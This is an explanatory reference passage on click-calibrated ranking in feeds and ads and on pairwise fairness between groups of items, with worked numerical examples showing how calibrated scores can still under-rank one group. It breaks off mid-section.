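# Click-Calibrated Ranking and Pairwise Fairness Between Groups of Items

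## How ranking by predicted clicks works, and two ways to judge it

Click-calibrated ranking orders items by the estimated probability that the user will click on each one, where the estimates match the click rates later observed. The items may be posts in a social feed, search results, advertisements, job openings or job candidates. Pairwise fairness is a standard for judging such a ranking when the items fall into groups, such as posts by men and posts by women. Roughly, an item the user clicked should have the same chance of ranking above an item the user passed over, whichever group the clicked item comes from. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed this standard at Google in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, because they worried that a recommender might systematically rank one group's items too low. A social network that did this to a demographic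 group's posts would limit how many people see them.

The groups here are groups of items, or of the people behind the items, not of viewers. A ranker's click estimates can be right for every group while the ranker still falls far short of pairwise fairness. Following a single request through the system shows how.

### One request, from candidates to list

When a member opens the LinkedIn app, the system receives data about the member and the context, such as the time and the device. Beutel and colleagues call this data a query, so the term covers a refreshed feed as well as a typed search.

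The platform holds far too many items to score each one carefully, so a retrieval stage first picks out plausible candidates. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. Methods that need little computation, such as nearest-neighbour search, cut millions of items to hundreds or thousands. Several models then score the remaining items, and a weighted sum of the scores sets the order. According to the paper, Meta, LinkedIn, Microsoft, X, Snapchat, Pinterest and Spotify all state or suggest that they use some variant of this process. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) describes an intermediate LinkedIn model that scores tens of thousands of candidates per request, with a time limit of 120 milliseconds that at least 99% of requests must meet.

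Next comes the ranking model proper. For the LinkedIn feed, as Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, it predicts how likely the member is to take each of several actions on each post: dwelling on it for a long time, say, or liking, commenting or sharing. A formula with fixed weights turns these predictions into one number per post, the posts line up by that number, and some business rules adjust the result before the member sees it. Instagram's feed works in much the same way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give its formula, which Meta calls the value model, as

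$$s(c) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(c)$$

where $p_j(c)$ is the predicted engagement of type $j$ with candidate $c$ and $w_j$ is the weight on that type. (The deployed version also multiplies some groups of terms.) Late-stage ranking applies it to a few hundred candidates per request, and Meta tunes the weights through live experiments. In the simplest case there is only one prediction, the click, and the system sorts the candidates by predicted click rate.

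The ranking model is trained on the log of past requests. Each training example is one showing of one item to one user, with a label of 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. Engineers call this pointwise training because the model fits each example separately. Training does not compare items from the same request, although the finished system will use the model to do so.

### Calibration, overall and within groups

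A predicted click rate is calibrated if it matches what users do: among the items that receive a score of 0.05, users click 5%. In symbols, with $y$ for the click and $f$ for the model's score,

$$E[\,y \mid f = p\,] = p \quad \text{for every score } p.$$

Group calibration requires the same equation to hold within each group of items. The invented figures below show how a model can pass the first test and fail the second.

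| Predicted click rate | Group A: clicks per showings | Group B: clicks per showings | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 2% |
| 0.05 | 600 of 10,000 (6%) | 400 of 10,000 (4%) | 5% |
| 0.10 | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 10% |

The right-hand column is perfect, but in the middle row the model underrates group A and overrates group B by one percentage point each, and the two errors cancel. Group calibration implies predictive parity, a weaker requirement that items with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. If, in the middle row, users had clicked 6% of the items in each group, the model would have had parity without being calibrated.

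*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta has put into hundreds of production models. The method aims at multicalibration, which means calibration within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Engineers name the features that matter, such as age or country, and the method searches for regions of those features where the predictions are miscalibrated. In live tests, it significantly outperformed a standard correction for the whole population on 24 of 27 models.

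Any statement about calibration also needs to specify a population. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, followed one score through Microsoft's ad system. The score predicted whether an ad would meet human-style relevance criteria, not whether a user would click it, so they could check it at every stage. The average gap between score and outcome was under 2 percentage points at the model's output, but about 8 after a filtering stage, with the same model. The filter had selected ads using information that the score did not contain, and among ads with equal scores, those it kept met the criteria less often than those it removed.

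"Calibrated recommendations" are lists that mirror a user's own mix of tastes, which is a different sense of "calibrated" from the one in this report. For example, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films gets recommendations in about that proportion. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveys this idea.

### Why training on clicks tends to calibrate the scores

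Most pointwise models minimise log loss, also called cross-entropy. For a prediction $p$ and a label $y$ the loss is

$$-\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

which is small when the model gave a high probability to what happened and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Suppose that users click a share $v$ of the items to which the model gives some score. The average loss on those items is lowest when the score equals $v$ (setting the derivative $-v/p + (1-v)/(1-p)$ to zero gives $p = v$). So if a model scores a batch of items at 0.10 and users click only 6% of them, relabelling that score as 0.06 cuts the average loss on the batch from about 0.237 to 0.227. A miscalibrated model has left an easy gain on the table.

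Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, make this exact by showing that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its scores would lower its expected loss. They suggest that this is why large neural networks often come out well calibrated. Such a network can represent simple relabellings with little added complexity, so training would usually have already found any reduction in loss they offer. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) extends this reasoning to calibration within groups, with results that cover log loss.

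This is only a tendency, though. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which logistic regression, a simple model that minimises log loss, is badly miscalibrated because its S-shaped curve cannot fit the data. In the same example, a model that predicts 0.5 for everything is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, a model that always predicts the average click rate is calibrated even though it cannot tell any item from another.

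Engineering shortcuts also break calibration. Because clicks are rare, firms often discard most of the unclicked examples to save computation. Hertel and colleagues report that LinkedIn's feed keeps one in ten. If users click an item 2% of the time, 1,000 showings produce 20 clicked examples and 980 unclicked ones, of which 98 are kept. A model that fits the remaining data will predict a click rate of 20/118, or about 17%, instead of 2%. Standard repairs include giving the remaining unclicked examples extra weight and adding a correction layer after the model, which *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) does for this kind of reason. Disney+ leaves the distortion in place. *DRanker* (2026), which describes the ranking model for the Disney+ homepage, notes that sampling random titles as negative examples makes the output a ranking score rather than a calibrated probability.

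### Why firms pay for calibrated scores

The 17% prediction would need no correction if only the order of items mattered. An item with a true click rate of 4% would be predicted at about 29%, still above the item with a true rate of 2%. Firms care about the size of the prediction because they use it in calculations.

Advertising is the clearest case. McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, analyse search auctions at Google in which each ad's score is the advertiser's bid for a click times the predicted click rate. This score estimates the value of showing the ad. Suppose one advertiser bids 2 dollars and has a true click rate of 0.02, and another bids 1 dollar and has a true click rate of 0.03. The first ad is worth 4 cents per showing and the second 3 cents. If the model overstates the second rate as 0.05, the second ad scores 5 cents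 and wins the slot, and the showing is worth a cent less than it could have been. Meta's advertiser documentation, *Bidding overview*, likewise describes an "effective bid" that depends on the bid and on the probability of the result the advertiser wants. Hallman (2026) writes in *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker* that the corresponding quantity at eBay is the probability of a sale times the revenue from it. For Spotify's ads, *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) lists badly ordered ads, lost revenue and wrong prices as consequences of miscalibration.

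Auctions can also make calibration impossible, because the predictions determine which ads are shown and therefore which produce data. McMahan and Muralidharan construct a case in which no prediction that results in ads being shown matches the observed click rate. Two ads share one prediction. Users click the first 70% of the time and the second 10%, and the first advertiser bids more. If the prediction is high, both ads appear and the observed rate is 40%. Lowering the prediction to 0.4 to match removes the second ad, which raises the observed rate to 70%. Raising the prediction to 0.7 brings the second ad back, and the observed rate returns to 40%.

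Feeds rank posts by a weighted sum of predictions for several actions, so if the model predicts likes at twice their true rate, likes count double. If the overstatement were the same for every post, a smaller weight on likes would cancel it, and experiments of the kind Meta runs might find that weight without anyone noticing the error. But no single weight on likes can correct the error if the model overstates them only for video. Hsu and colleagues prove that when each prediction is calibrated given the values of all the others, weights proportional to what users value produce the recommendation with the highest expected benefit to the user. This condition is stricter than calibrating each prediction separately. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) points out that several models can each be calibrated alone while their weighted sum is not.

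### Pairwise accuracy and pairwise fairness

Calibration doesn't measure whether a particular list is ranked well. Beutel and colleagues give the example of a clicked item that the model had scored at 0.6. The score was 0.4 too low as a forecast, but if every other candidate scored lower, the item still ranked first and the error did the user no harm. To know whether the model ranked the item well, we have to compare it with the other candidates for the same query.

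Pairwise accuracy does this. It is the probability that the ranker places a clicked item above an unclicked one from the same query. Writing $s$ for the final score after any weighting,

$$P\big(s_j > s_{j'} \;\big|\; y_j = 1,\; y_{j'} = 0\big).$$

A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The score covers only the candidates that retrieval passes to the ranker, so it is unaffected if retrieval drops a group's items. Beutel and colleagues state that they assume retrieval is in some sense fair.

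With two groups of items, *a* and *b*, intra-group accuracy covers pairs in which both items belong to the same group. Inter-group accuracy, A(a,b), covers pairs in which the clicked item is from *a* and the unclicked one from *b*; A(b,a) covers the reverse. Suppose A(a,b) is 0.8 and A(b,a) is 0.5. Then the clicked item ranks above the unclicked one in 80% of pairs when the clicked item is from *a*, but in only 50% when it is from *b*. The difference, 0.3, is the pairwise gap, and group *b* is called under-ranked, whatever the cause.

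Beutel and colleagues define three versions of fairness on this basis:

- Pairwise fairness: a clicked item has the same chance of standing above an unclicked item, of any group, whether the clicked item is from *a* or from *b*.
- Intra-group pairwise fairness: the ranker is equally accurate within *a* and within *b*.
- Inter-group pairwise fairness: A(a,b) equals A(b,a), so the gap is zero.

All three also require the comparison to hold at each level of engagement after the click, such as time spent reading or a purchase, between clicked items that led to the same amount of it. Without this condition, a ranker could score well by promoting clickbait, which draws clicks that users do not value afterwards. The condition applies only to the clicked item, because nobody can observe what the user would have done with the other one. Beutel and colleagues sort engagement into a few bands and compare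 the groups within each.

The paper's example, with three items from each group and one click per list, shows most clearly why to separate the inter-group part from the rest.

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Order, top to bottom | A2, A3, B1, **A1**, B2, B3 | A1, A2, A3, **B1**, B2, B3 |
| Clicked item | A1 | B1 |
| Unclicked items it beats, all | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Same group | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
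| Other group | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Overall pairwise accuracy is 2/5 in both lists, and both clicked items are in fourth place. In the first list, the ranker's mistakes are spread over both groups: A1 ranks below two items of its own group and one of the other. In the second, the ranker put the clicked item first among the B items but placed the whole group below every A item. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy within groups and accuracy between groups, so good ordering within a group can hide poor placement of the group as a whole. One click per list isn't enough to judge a ranker, because the definitions concern averages over many queries. Estimating those averages from a click log takes some care, since users click more on items that are already near the top.

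*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) classifies statistical tests of group fairness by the data they use: the output alone, the output and the true outcome (as in pairwise fairness), or the predicted probability and the true outcome (as in group calibration). Pairwise fairness and group calibration both require click data. A calibration check groups items with the same score and counts the clicks, while a pairwise check starts with the clicks and looks at how the items were ordered.

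Calibration concerns whether scores match actual click rates, while pairwise fairness concerns where the clicked items rank, so either can change without the other. Halving every predicted click rate in a system that sorts by it ruins calibration but moves no items, so every pairwise figure stays the same. *MLPlatt* (2026) converts a ranker's arbitrary scores into click probabilities without changing the order. At eBay, Hallman added information from a second model, trained on pairs, to the pointwise scores. This improved the ability to separate sales from non-sales by 0.27% but raised one measure of calibration error by about 35%. Beutel and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated within every group and still violate pairwise fairness.

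## How differences in click rate turn into a pairwise gap

The proof uses a very crude model that scores every item by its group's base rate (the average click rate of the group's items) and uses no other information about the item. Suppose users click 6% of group *a*'s items and 4% of group *b*'s. Every *a* item scores 0.06 and every *b* item scores 0.04. These scores match the actual click rates, so the model is calibrated within each group. But they also rank every *a* item above every *b* item. A clicked *a* item always ranks above an unclicked *b* item, so A(a,b) is 1, and a clicked *b* item never ranks above an unclicked *a* item, so A(b,a) is 0. Beutel and colleagues call this result Lemma 1.

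In a list with 20 items from each group, the *a* items fill places 1 to 20 in random order and the *b* items fill places 21 to 40. The average position of clicked items is 10.5 for *a* and 30.5 for *b*. Base rates of 4.1% and 4.0% would give the same figures.

Another common check is whether the model's mean squared error is the same for both groups. Lemma 2 shows that passing this check does not guarantee pairwise fairness. For a group with base rate $\bar y$, the crude model's error is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, so two different base rates give the same error only if they sum to one. With base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the error is 0.21 in each group, but the pairwise gap is still 1. This case won't occur in a feed, where click rates are a few percent, but one counterexample is enough to prove the lemma.

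Unlike this model, a real ranker separates good items from bad ones within each group, so some *b* items will outrank some *a* items. How much of the gap is left?

### From calibrated scores to inter-group accuracy

The following derivation is this reference's own. Let $P_a$ and $P_b$ be the scores of two candidates for the same query, one from each group. Assume that the scores are group-calibrated and drawn independently from their groups, that clicks on the two items are independent given the scores, and that the user looks at both items wherever they appear in the list.

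The chance that the user clicks the *a* item and passes over the *b* item is then $P_a(1-P_b)$. A(a,b) is the share of such pairs in which the *a* item has the higher score:

$$A(a,b) = \frac{E\big[\,P_a(1-P_b)\,;\; P_a > P_b\,\big]}{\operatorname{mean}(P_a)\,\big(1-\operatorname{mean}(P_b)\big)}$$

The condition after the semicolon means that pairs in which $P_a$ is not the higher score enter the average as zero. Each part has a plain meaning:

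- $P_a$ is the chance of a click on the *a* item. It can stand in for the click itself because the scores are calibrated. An item at 0.10 supplies five times as many clicks as an item at 0.02, so it counts five times as much.
- $1-P_b$ is the chance that the user passes over the *b* item. When click rates are a few percent this is always close to 1 and makes little difference.
- The condition $P_a > P_b$ keeps the pairs that the ranker puts in the right order.
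- The denominator is how often the *a* item gets the only click, in whichever order the two items stand. Independence allows it to split into a product of two averages, and calibration makes those averages the groups' base rates.

Swapping a and b in the formula gives A(b,a). Half of any tied pairs count as correct. Lemma 1 is the case in which each score is a constant, so A(a,b) is 1 and A(b,a) is 0. With more than two groups, the formula applies to each ordered pair of groups, and *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019) arranges the resulting accuracies in a square table.

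The formula contains no click data. If the scores are calibrated, their distribution determines how accurate the ranking will be. Medical statisticians already use this calculation for a single population. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2019) computes, without using outcomes, the accuracy that a risk model would have if its probabilities were right. *Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) weights each patient by $p$ as a possible case and by $1-p$ as a possible non-case, as above. In one of its examples, a model is calibrated in two populations, but the predictor varies half as much in the second. The model ranks a case above a non-case 74% of the time in the first population and 64% in the second.

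### A worked example

In this example, half of group *a*'s items score 0.10 and half score 0.02, while half of group *b*'s items score 0.07 and half score 0.01. Each score equals the click rate of the items that receive it, so users click 10% of the items scored 0.10. The base rates are again 6% and 4%. Randomly pairing items from *a* with items from *b* gives four equally common kinds of pair. The table shows how many of 10,000 pairs of each kind have exactly one clicked item.

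| Score of *a* item | Score of *b* item | Ranked higher | Only *a* item clicked | Only *b* item clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | *a* | 930 | 630 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | *a* | 990 | 90 |
| 0.02 | 0.07 | *b* | 186 | 686 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | *a* | 198 | 98 |
| All pairs | | | 2,304 | 1,504 |

For instance, the count of 930 is 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.93. Dividing any count by 10,000 gives that kind of pair's weight in the formula.

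When only the *a* item gets a click, it ranks higher in 930 + 990 + 198 = 2,118 of 2,304 pairs, so A(a,b) is about 0.92. When only the *b* item gets a click, it ranks higher in 686 of 1,504 pairs, so A(b,a) is about 0.46, slightly worse than random ordering. In a list of 40 items, ten at each score, the average clicked item from *a* would rank about 9th and the average clicked item from *b* 18th.

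Checking each group separately would not reveal this. With ties split at random, intra-group accuracy is 0.68 in group *a* and 0.70 in group *b*, so the ranker is slightly better at ordering items within group *b*, the group it ranks low.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, found the same pattern in real data about people rather than items in a feed. They apply the same measure as A(a,b) to risk scores and call it xAUC. In one test, they used records of US defendants from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, to fit a model in which a high score meant a low risk of violent reoffending. The scores were well calibrated within each racial group. Accuracy within groups was 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants, so a within-group check would slightly favour the Black group. Between groups, the model ranked a Black defendant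 who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who did in 60% of pairs. It ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a Black defendant who did in 81% of pairs. A ranking model that was calibrated after training gave 60% and 83%.

Each pair that lowers A(b,a) has a clicked *b* item ranked too low and an unclicked *a* item ranked too high. The worked example has 630 + 90 + 98 = 818 such pairs, and only 186 with the opposite mistake. As Kallus and Zhou note, the gap can equally be written as the difference between the two rates of misranking, which here is 818/1,504 minus 186/2,304, or about 0.54 minus 0.08. In *Dissatisfaction Induced by Pairwise Swaps*, Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023) interpret such counts as the dissatisfaction of producers who see less relevant items from the other group ranked above their own. They also point out that the usual measures give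 a misplaced pair at the bottom of the list, where few users look, the same weight as one at the top.

### Why a modest difference becomes a large one

Group *a*'s base rate is only two percentage points higher than group *b*'s. The pairwise gap is much larger because sorting depends only on which of two scores is higher, not on how much higher it is.

In pairs that set an *a* item with a click rate of 0.10 against a *b* item with a click rate of 0.07, when the user clicks just one of the two, it is the *a* item about 60% of the time (930 of 1,560). The ranker always puts the *a* item on top because this gets the most pairs right. It is right whenever the user clicks only the *a* item and wrong whenever the user clicks only the *b* item. So within any single row of the table, one group has an accuracy of 1 and the other has 0, as in Lemma 1. Group *b* scores above zero overall because its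 better items sometimes meet group *a*'s worse ones.

Suppose group *b*'s items improve, so that users click them at rates of 0.099 and 0.019, and their scores rise to match without changing the order of the items. The base rates are now nearly equal, at 6.0% and 5.9%, but the gap has grown slightly, because A(a,b) is still 0.92 and A(b,a) is 0.44. If both of *b*'s rates rise by another 0.2 percentage points, to 0.101 and 0.021, the gap reverses, with A(a,b) falling to 0.43 and A(b,a) rising to 0.92.

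*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives a similar example with six job candidates. Employers find the three men relevant 80%, 79% and 78% of the time, and the three women 77%, 76% and 75% of the time, so sorting by relevance puts all the men first. If attention falls off with place $j$ as $1/\log_2(1+j)$, a standard assumption, the men receive an average of 0.71 units each and the women 0.39. The women get 45% less attention for an average difference of three percentage points in relevance. (The paper puts the shortfall at 30%, which looks like the difference in units rather than a percentage.) In pairwise terms, if judgments of different candidates are independent, an employer who wants only one of a man and a woman wants the man about 54% of the time, but the man ranks higher in every such case.

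Better predictions of relevance would not remove this effect of sorting. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, observe that even a system with a perfect model of relevance has to put the items in some order, so a small difference in value can bring the producers very different returns. Sorting does benefit users. Singh and Joachims cite the probability ranking principle, a long-standing result in information retrieval, under which sorting by probability of relevance gives users the most benefit on a broad range of measures. In the pairs that match a click rate of 0.10 with one of 0.07, sorting gets 930 of 1,560 right. Ordering them by coin toss would give both groups an accuracy of 0.5 but get only 780 right.

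Adjusting the scores does not always help, because the items are still sorted by score. In Lemma 1's example, raising every *b* score changes nothing until the *b* items overtake the *a* items, and then the whole gap reverses. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, build a proof on the same structure. Each group has one type of item, so any fixed scoring rule without ties must put the same group first in every query, whatever mix of items the query contains. However, they measure fairness differently, by comparing the engagement each group receives per item.

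### What makes the gap larger or smaller

An example with two scores per group exaggerates how abruptly the order can flip. Real scores spread over a range, so a slight shift in one group reverses only some of the pairs. The share that reverses depends on the difference between the groups relative to the spread of scores within them.

Kallus and Zhou give a formula that allows a smoother test. If scores are normally distributed among the clicked and the unclicked items of each group, then

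$$A(a,b) = \Phi\big(d/\sqrt{T}\,\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $d$ is the average score of clicked *a* items minus the average score of unclicked *b* items, and $T$ is the variance of the first set of scores plus the variance of the second. A click rate cannot be exactly normal, since it stops at 0 and 1, but its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, can be, and converting to log-odds leaves the order unchanged. Let all the variances on that scale equal $v$, so that $T = 2v$. Calibration then requires the clicked and unclicked means to sit $v/2$ above and below the log-odds of the group's base rate. For base rates of 6% and 4%, those log-odds differ by 0.427, so

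$$A(a,b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{v+0.427}{\sqrt{2v}}\right), \qquad A(b,a)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{v-0.427}{\sqrt{2v}}\right).$$

A larger $v$ means the model is better at distinguishing good items from bad ones, equally so in both groups. The table shows results for three values of $v$ and, for comparison, the two extremes.

| Model | Accuracy within each group | A(a,b) | A(b,a) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
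| Group average only (Lemma 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| $v = 0.25$ | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| $v = 1$ | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| $v = 4$ | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Perfect foresight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The base rates are the same in every row. With little to go on besides the group, a calibrated model leans on the group average, and the gap is wide. As the model learns more about individual items, the difference in base rates matters less. Near-equal base rates also behave as one would hope: at $v = 1$, rates of 6.0% and 5.9% leave a gap of less than 0.01, against 0.48 in the two-score example. (Uneven knowledge of the two groups can open a gap even when the base rates are equal.)

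The gap also depends on which items meet in the same query, so the assumption that the two scores are independent matters. In the earlier example, the scores were 0.10 and 0.02 for group *a* and 0.07 and 0.01 for group *b*. The differences within each group could come from the users, with half the queries from keen users, who click *a* items at 0.10 and *b* items at 0.07, and half from users who click little, at 0.02 and 0.01. Each group would have the same scores as before and be just as well calibrated, but the *a* item would have the higher score in every query, so A(a,b) would be 1 and A(b,a) would be 0.

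Alternatively, suppose the users differ in taste. Half of them click *a* items at 0.10 and *b* items at 0.01, while the rest click *a* items at 0.02 and *b* items at 0.07. Then A(a,b) is 0.84 and A(b,a) is 0.88, so group *b* is slightly ahead. The same two sets of calibrated scores can therefore produce a gap of 1, 0.46, or roughly zero, and a chart of calibration by group is identical in all three cases. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues, 2023) warns that comparing calibration curves across groups ignores how often, and where, the groups' items compete. For queries like these, the formula's denominator must be the average of $P_a(1-P_b)$ over pairs that occur together, not the product of two separate averages. The scores must also be right for each kind of user, as they are in these examples, and not just on average across users.

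### No item was misjudged

In the worked example, the ranker made no error about any item, given the information it had. Users click 7% of the *b* items scored 0.07 and 10% of the *a* items scored 0.10, as predicted. In the 630 pairs where the 0.07 item gets the only click, the ranker had no information beforehand that distinguished that item from others with the same score. A model with more information might have separated them, but this one gave the same score to items that looked equally likely to be clicked, whichever group they came from.

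Korevaar and colleagues propose testing for misjudgment directly, by taking pairs of items from the same query with nearly equal scores and checking whether one group's items do systematically better than the other's. Averages over all pairs mix these close pairs with pairs of very different items. If the scores were as exact as those in the worked example, the test would show no sign that the ranker undervalues group *b*.

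In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) construct a similar case for selection rather than ranking. Their model gives every person's exact risk and is equally accurate within both groups, whose base rates are two thirds and one third. As the cut-off for selection moves, first one group and then the other can be heavily over-represented among those selected, compared with its share of positive outcomes. Over-representation also shifts with the cut-off in the worked example, where group *a* earns 60% of the clicks. Group *a* holds every place in the top quarter of the list, where all the items score 0.10, but only half the places in the top half. A platform that showed only the top half would therefore give group *a* slightly too few places for its share of clicks, even though the pairwise gap strongly favours it. These figures alone cannot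 show whether the gap wrongs group *b*.

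## How uneven information about groups creates a gap

The worked examples above relied on a difference in base rates. A gap can also arise between groups with identical base rates if the model has more information about one group's items than about the other's.

Suppose users click 6% of the items in each group. The model can distinguish good items from bad ones in group *a*, where half the items score 0.10 and half score 0.02. It has no information that separates the items in group *b*, so they all score 0.06. Both sets of scores are group-calibrated. The ranker puts the better half of group *a* first, then all of group *b*, then the rest of group *a*. By the accuracy formula in the previous section, A(a,b) is 0.83 and A(b,a) is 0.52, so group *b* is under-ranked.

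Every *b* item has the same score, so both figures depend only on which of group *a*'s items score above it and which score below. A(a,b) is the share of group *a*'s clicks that go to items scored above group *b*. Those items are the better half of group *a*, and they get five-sixths of its clicks. A(b,a) is the share of group *a*'s unclicked items that score below group *b*. That share is only 52%, because users don't click 90% of the items even in the better half.

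Suppose instead that the model can pick out a small set of excellent items. In group *a*, 10% of items score 0.42 and 90% score 0.02, which still averages 0.06. The excellent items supply 70% of the group's clicks, so A(a,b) falls to 0.70. But 94% of the group's unclicked items score below group *b*, so A(b,a) rises to 0.94. The gap has reversed, although the model still has no information about group *b*. The gap is zero at some point between these two cases.

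| Scores in group *a* (group *b* always 0.06) | A(a,b) | A(b,a) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at 0.10, 50% at 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 27% at 0.168, 73% at 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10% at 0.42, 90% at 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Smoother scores can also leave no gap. Take the earlier model with normally distributed log-odds, and give the groups the same base rate but different variances, $v_a$ and $v_b$. Only the variances then remain in the formula:

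$$A(a,b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(v_a+v_b)/2}{\sqrt{v_a+v_b}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{v_a+v_b}\right).$$

Swapping *a* and *b* does not change the accuracy between groups. With $v_a = 4$ and $v_b = 0.25$, accuracy is 0.92 within group *a* and 0.64 within group *b*, but A(a,b) and A(b,a) are both 0.85. Poor information about a group can therefore leave it under-ranked, over-ranked or neither, depending on the shape of the score distribution.

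### Who gets the top of the list

The gap can be zero even when one group holds nearly all the top places. In the smooth example, with a base rate of 6% and groups of equal size, about 8% of group *a*'s items score above 0.2, compared with 0.2% of group *b*'s, so group *a* holds 98% of the places above that score. Among clicked items, 62% of group *a*'s score above 0.2, compared with less than 1% of group *b*'s.

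The gap arises because a calibrated model with little information about an item has to score it near the average. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for selecting candidates. True quality has the same normal distribution in both groups, but the selector's observations are noisier for one group. The best estimate of a candidate's quality lies between the observation and the average, and is closer to the average when the noise is greater. With one set of the paper's figures, a candidate who appears to be one unit above average is estimated to be 0.1 units above it in the noisier group and 0.96 in the other. Selecting by these estimates takes a smaller share of the noisier group than of the other when fewer than half of all candidates are selected, and a larger share when more than half are.

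Selecting by the raw observations has the opposite effect, because noise produces extreme scores. Emelianov and colleagues show that, in this case, choosing the same share of each group always raises the average quality of those selected. But the benefit comes from correcting for noise that the best estimates already discount, so equal shares cannot improve on those estimates. A calibrated click rate behaves like a best estimate, and few users look past the top of a feed, so the group the model has less information about will usually be underrepresented there.

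Petersen and colleagues saw this in a model that used national registry data to predict depression. Accuracy within groups ranged from 0.6 to 0.75. Groups with higher accuracy tended to receive more extreme risk estimates, so a programme that selected people by risk would reach people in those groups sooner.

### Where uneven information comes from

One cause is a shortage of data. Suppose the average click rate is 6%, and the model gives that average as much weight as 100 showings. An item with 100 clicks in 1,000 showings gets an estimate of (6 + 100)/1,100, or 9.6%. A new item with 2 clicks in 20 showings has the same 10% click rate, but its estimate is (6 + 2)/120, or 6.7%. Both estimates are reasonable. If most of a group's items are new, its scores will cluster near the average. The shortage can persist because items that rank low get few showings, unless the platform deliberately shows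 some of them to learn about them.

Another cause is that the features may describe one group better than the other. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) gives the example of applicants whose schools offer no Advanced Placement classes, the college-level courses that many American high schools teach. A model that relies on grades from these classes has less information about such applicants, however many past applicants it was trained on.

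The two causes need different remedies. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a model's error in each group into three parts: error from a limited sample, error from a type of model that fits the group badly, and noise that no model using the same features could remove. More examples reduce the sampling error, but if the groups differ in noise, only new features can equalise their errors without making predictions worse for someone. To see which problem they have, engineers can train the model on samples of increasing size and plot each group's error. The error typically falls and then flattens out. If it flattens out at different levels for different groups, more data of the same kind will not close the difference.

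Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, argue that with better information, a decision-maker can often be fair while giving up less benefit. They call one calibrated model a refinement of another if it splits items that shared a score into finer classes whose scores still average to the old one. For any fixed number of selections, a refinement finds at least as many good candidates as the original model. They also prove that when a decision-maker picks the best selection rule subject to a fairness requirement, a refinement allows less disparity for the same benefit.

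However, these results concern well-chosen selection rules. With a plain sort, the gap between groups can grow as information improves. If the model had no information about either group in the first example, every item would score 0.06, and both inter-group accuracies would be 0.50. Adding information about group *a* alone raises them to 0.83 and 0.52, a gap of 0.31. If the model then gets as much information about group *b*, both accuracies become 0.68.

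### Taking an equal share of each group's relevant items

Rastogi and Joachims propose a way to rank fairly while the information about groups is still uneven. Their method is for lists that a person works through, such as applications to a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The model has a lot of information about the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 0.01 chance. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each of them a 0.1 chance. The scores are calibrated in each group, and the base rates are almost equal, at 9.9% and 10%.

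If the staff read files in order of score and admit everyone they find qualified, they fill the college after about 556 files, all from the majority. About 200 minority applicants are also qualified, but the staff never open their files.

Pairwise accuracy would not flag this case. With the majority as group *a*, A(a,b) is 0.91 and A(b,a) is 0.99, so the minority appears slightly ahead. The measure counts the whole list, including the 9,000 weak majority applicants ranked below the minority, even though nobody will read their files or the minority's. An example in Rastogi's (2024) slides on the paper has 1,000 candidates at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.1 in one group, and 2,000 at 0.5 in the other. Both inter-group accuracies are exactly 0.90, yet all 100 people selected come from the first group.

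The paper's own criterion, equal-opportunity ranking, looks at every depth separately. For each number of places $k$, the top $k$ should contain the same expected share of each group's relevant items:

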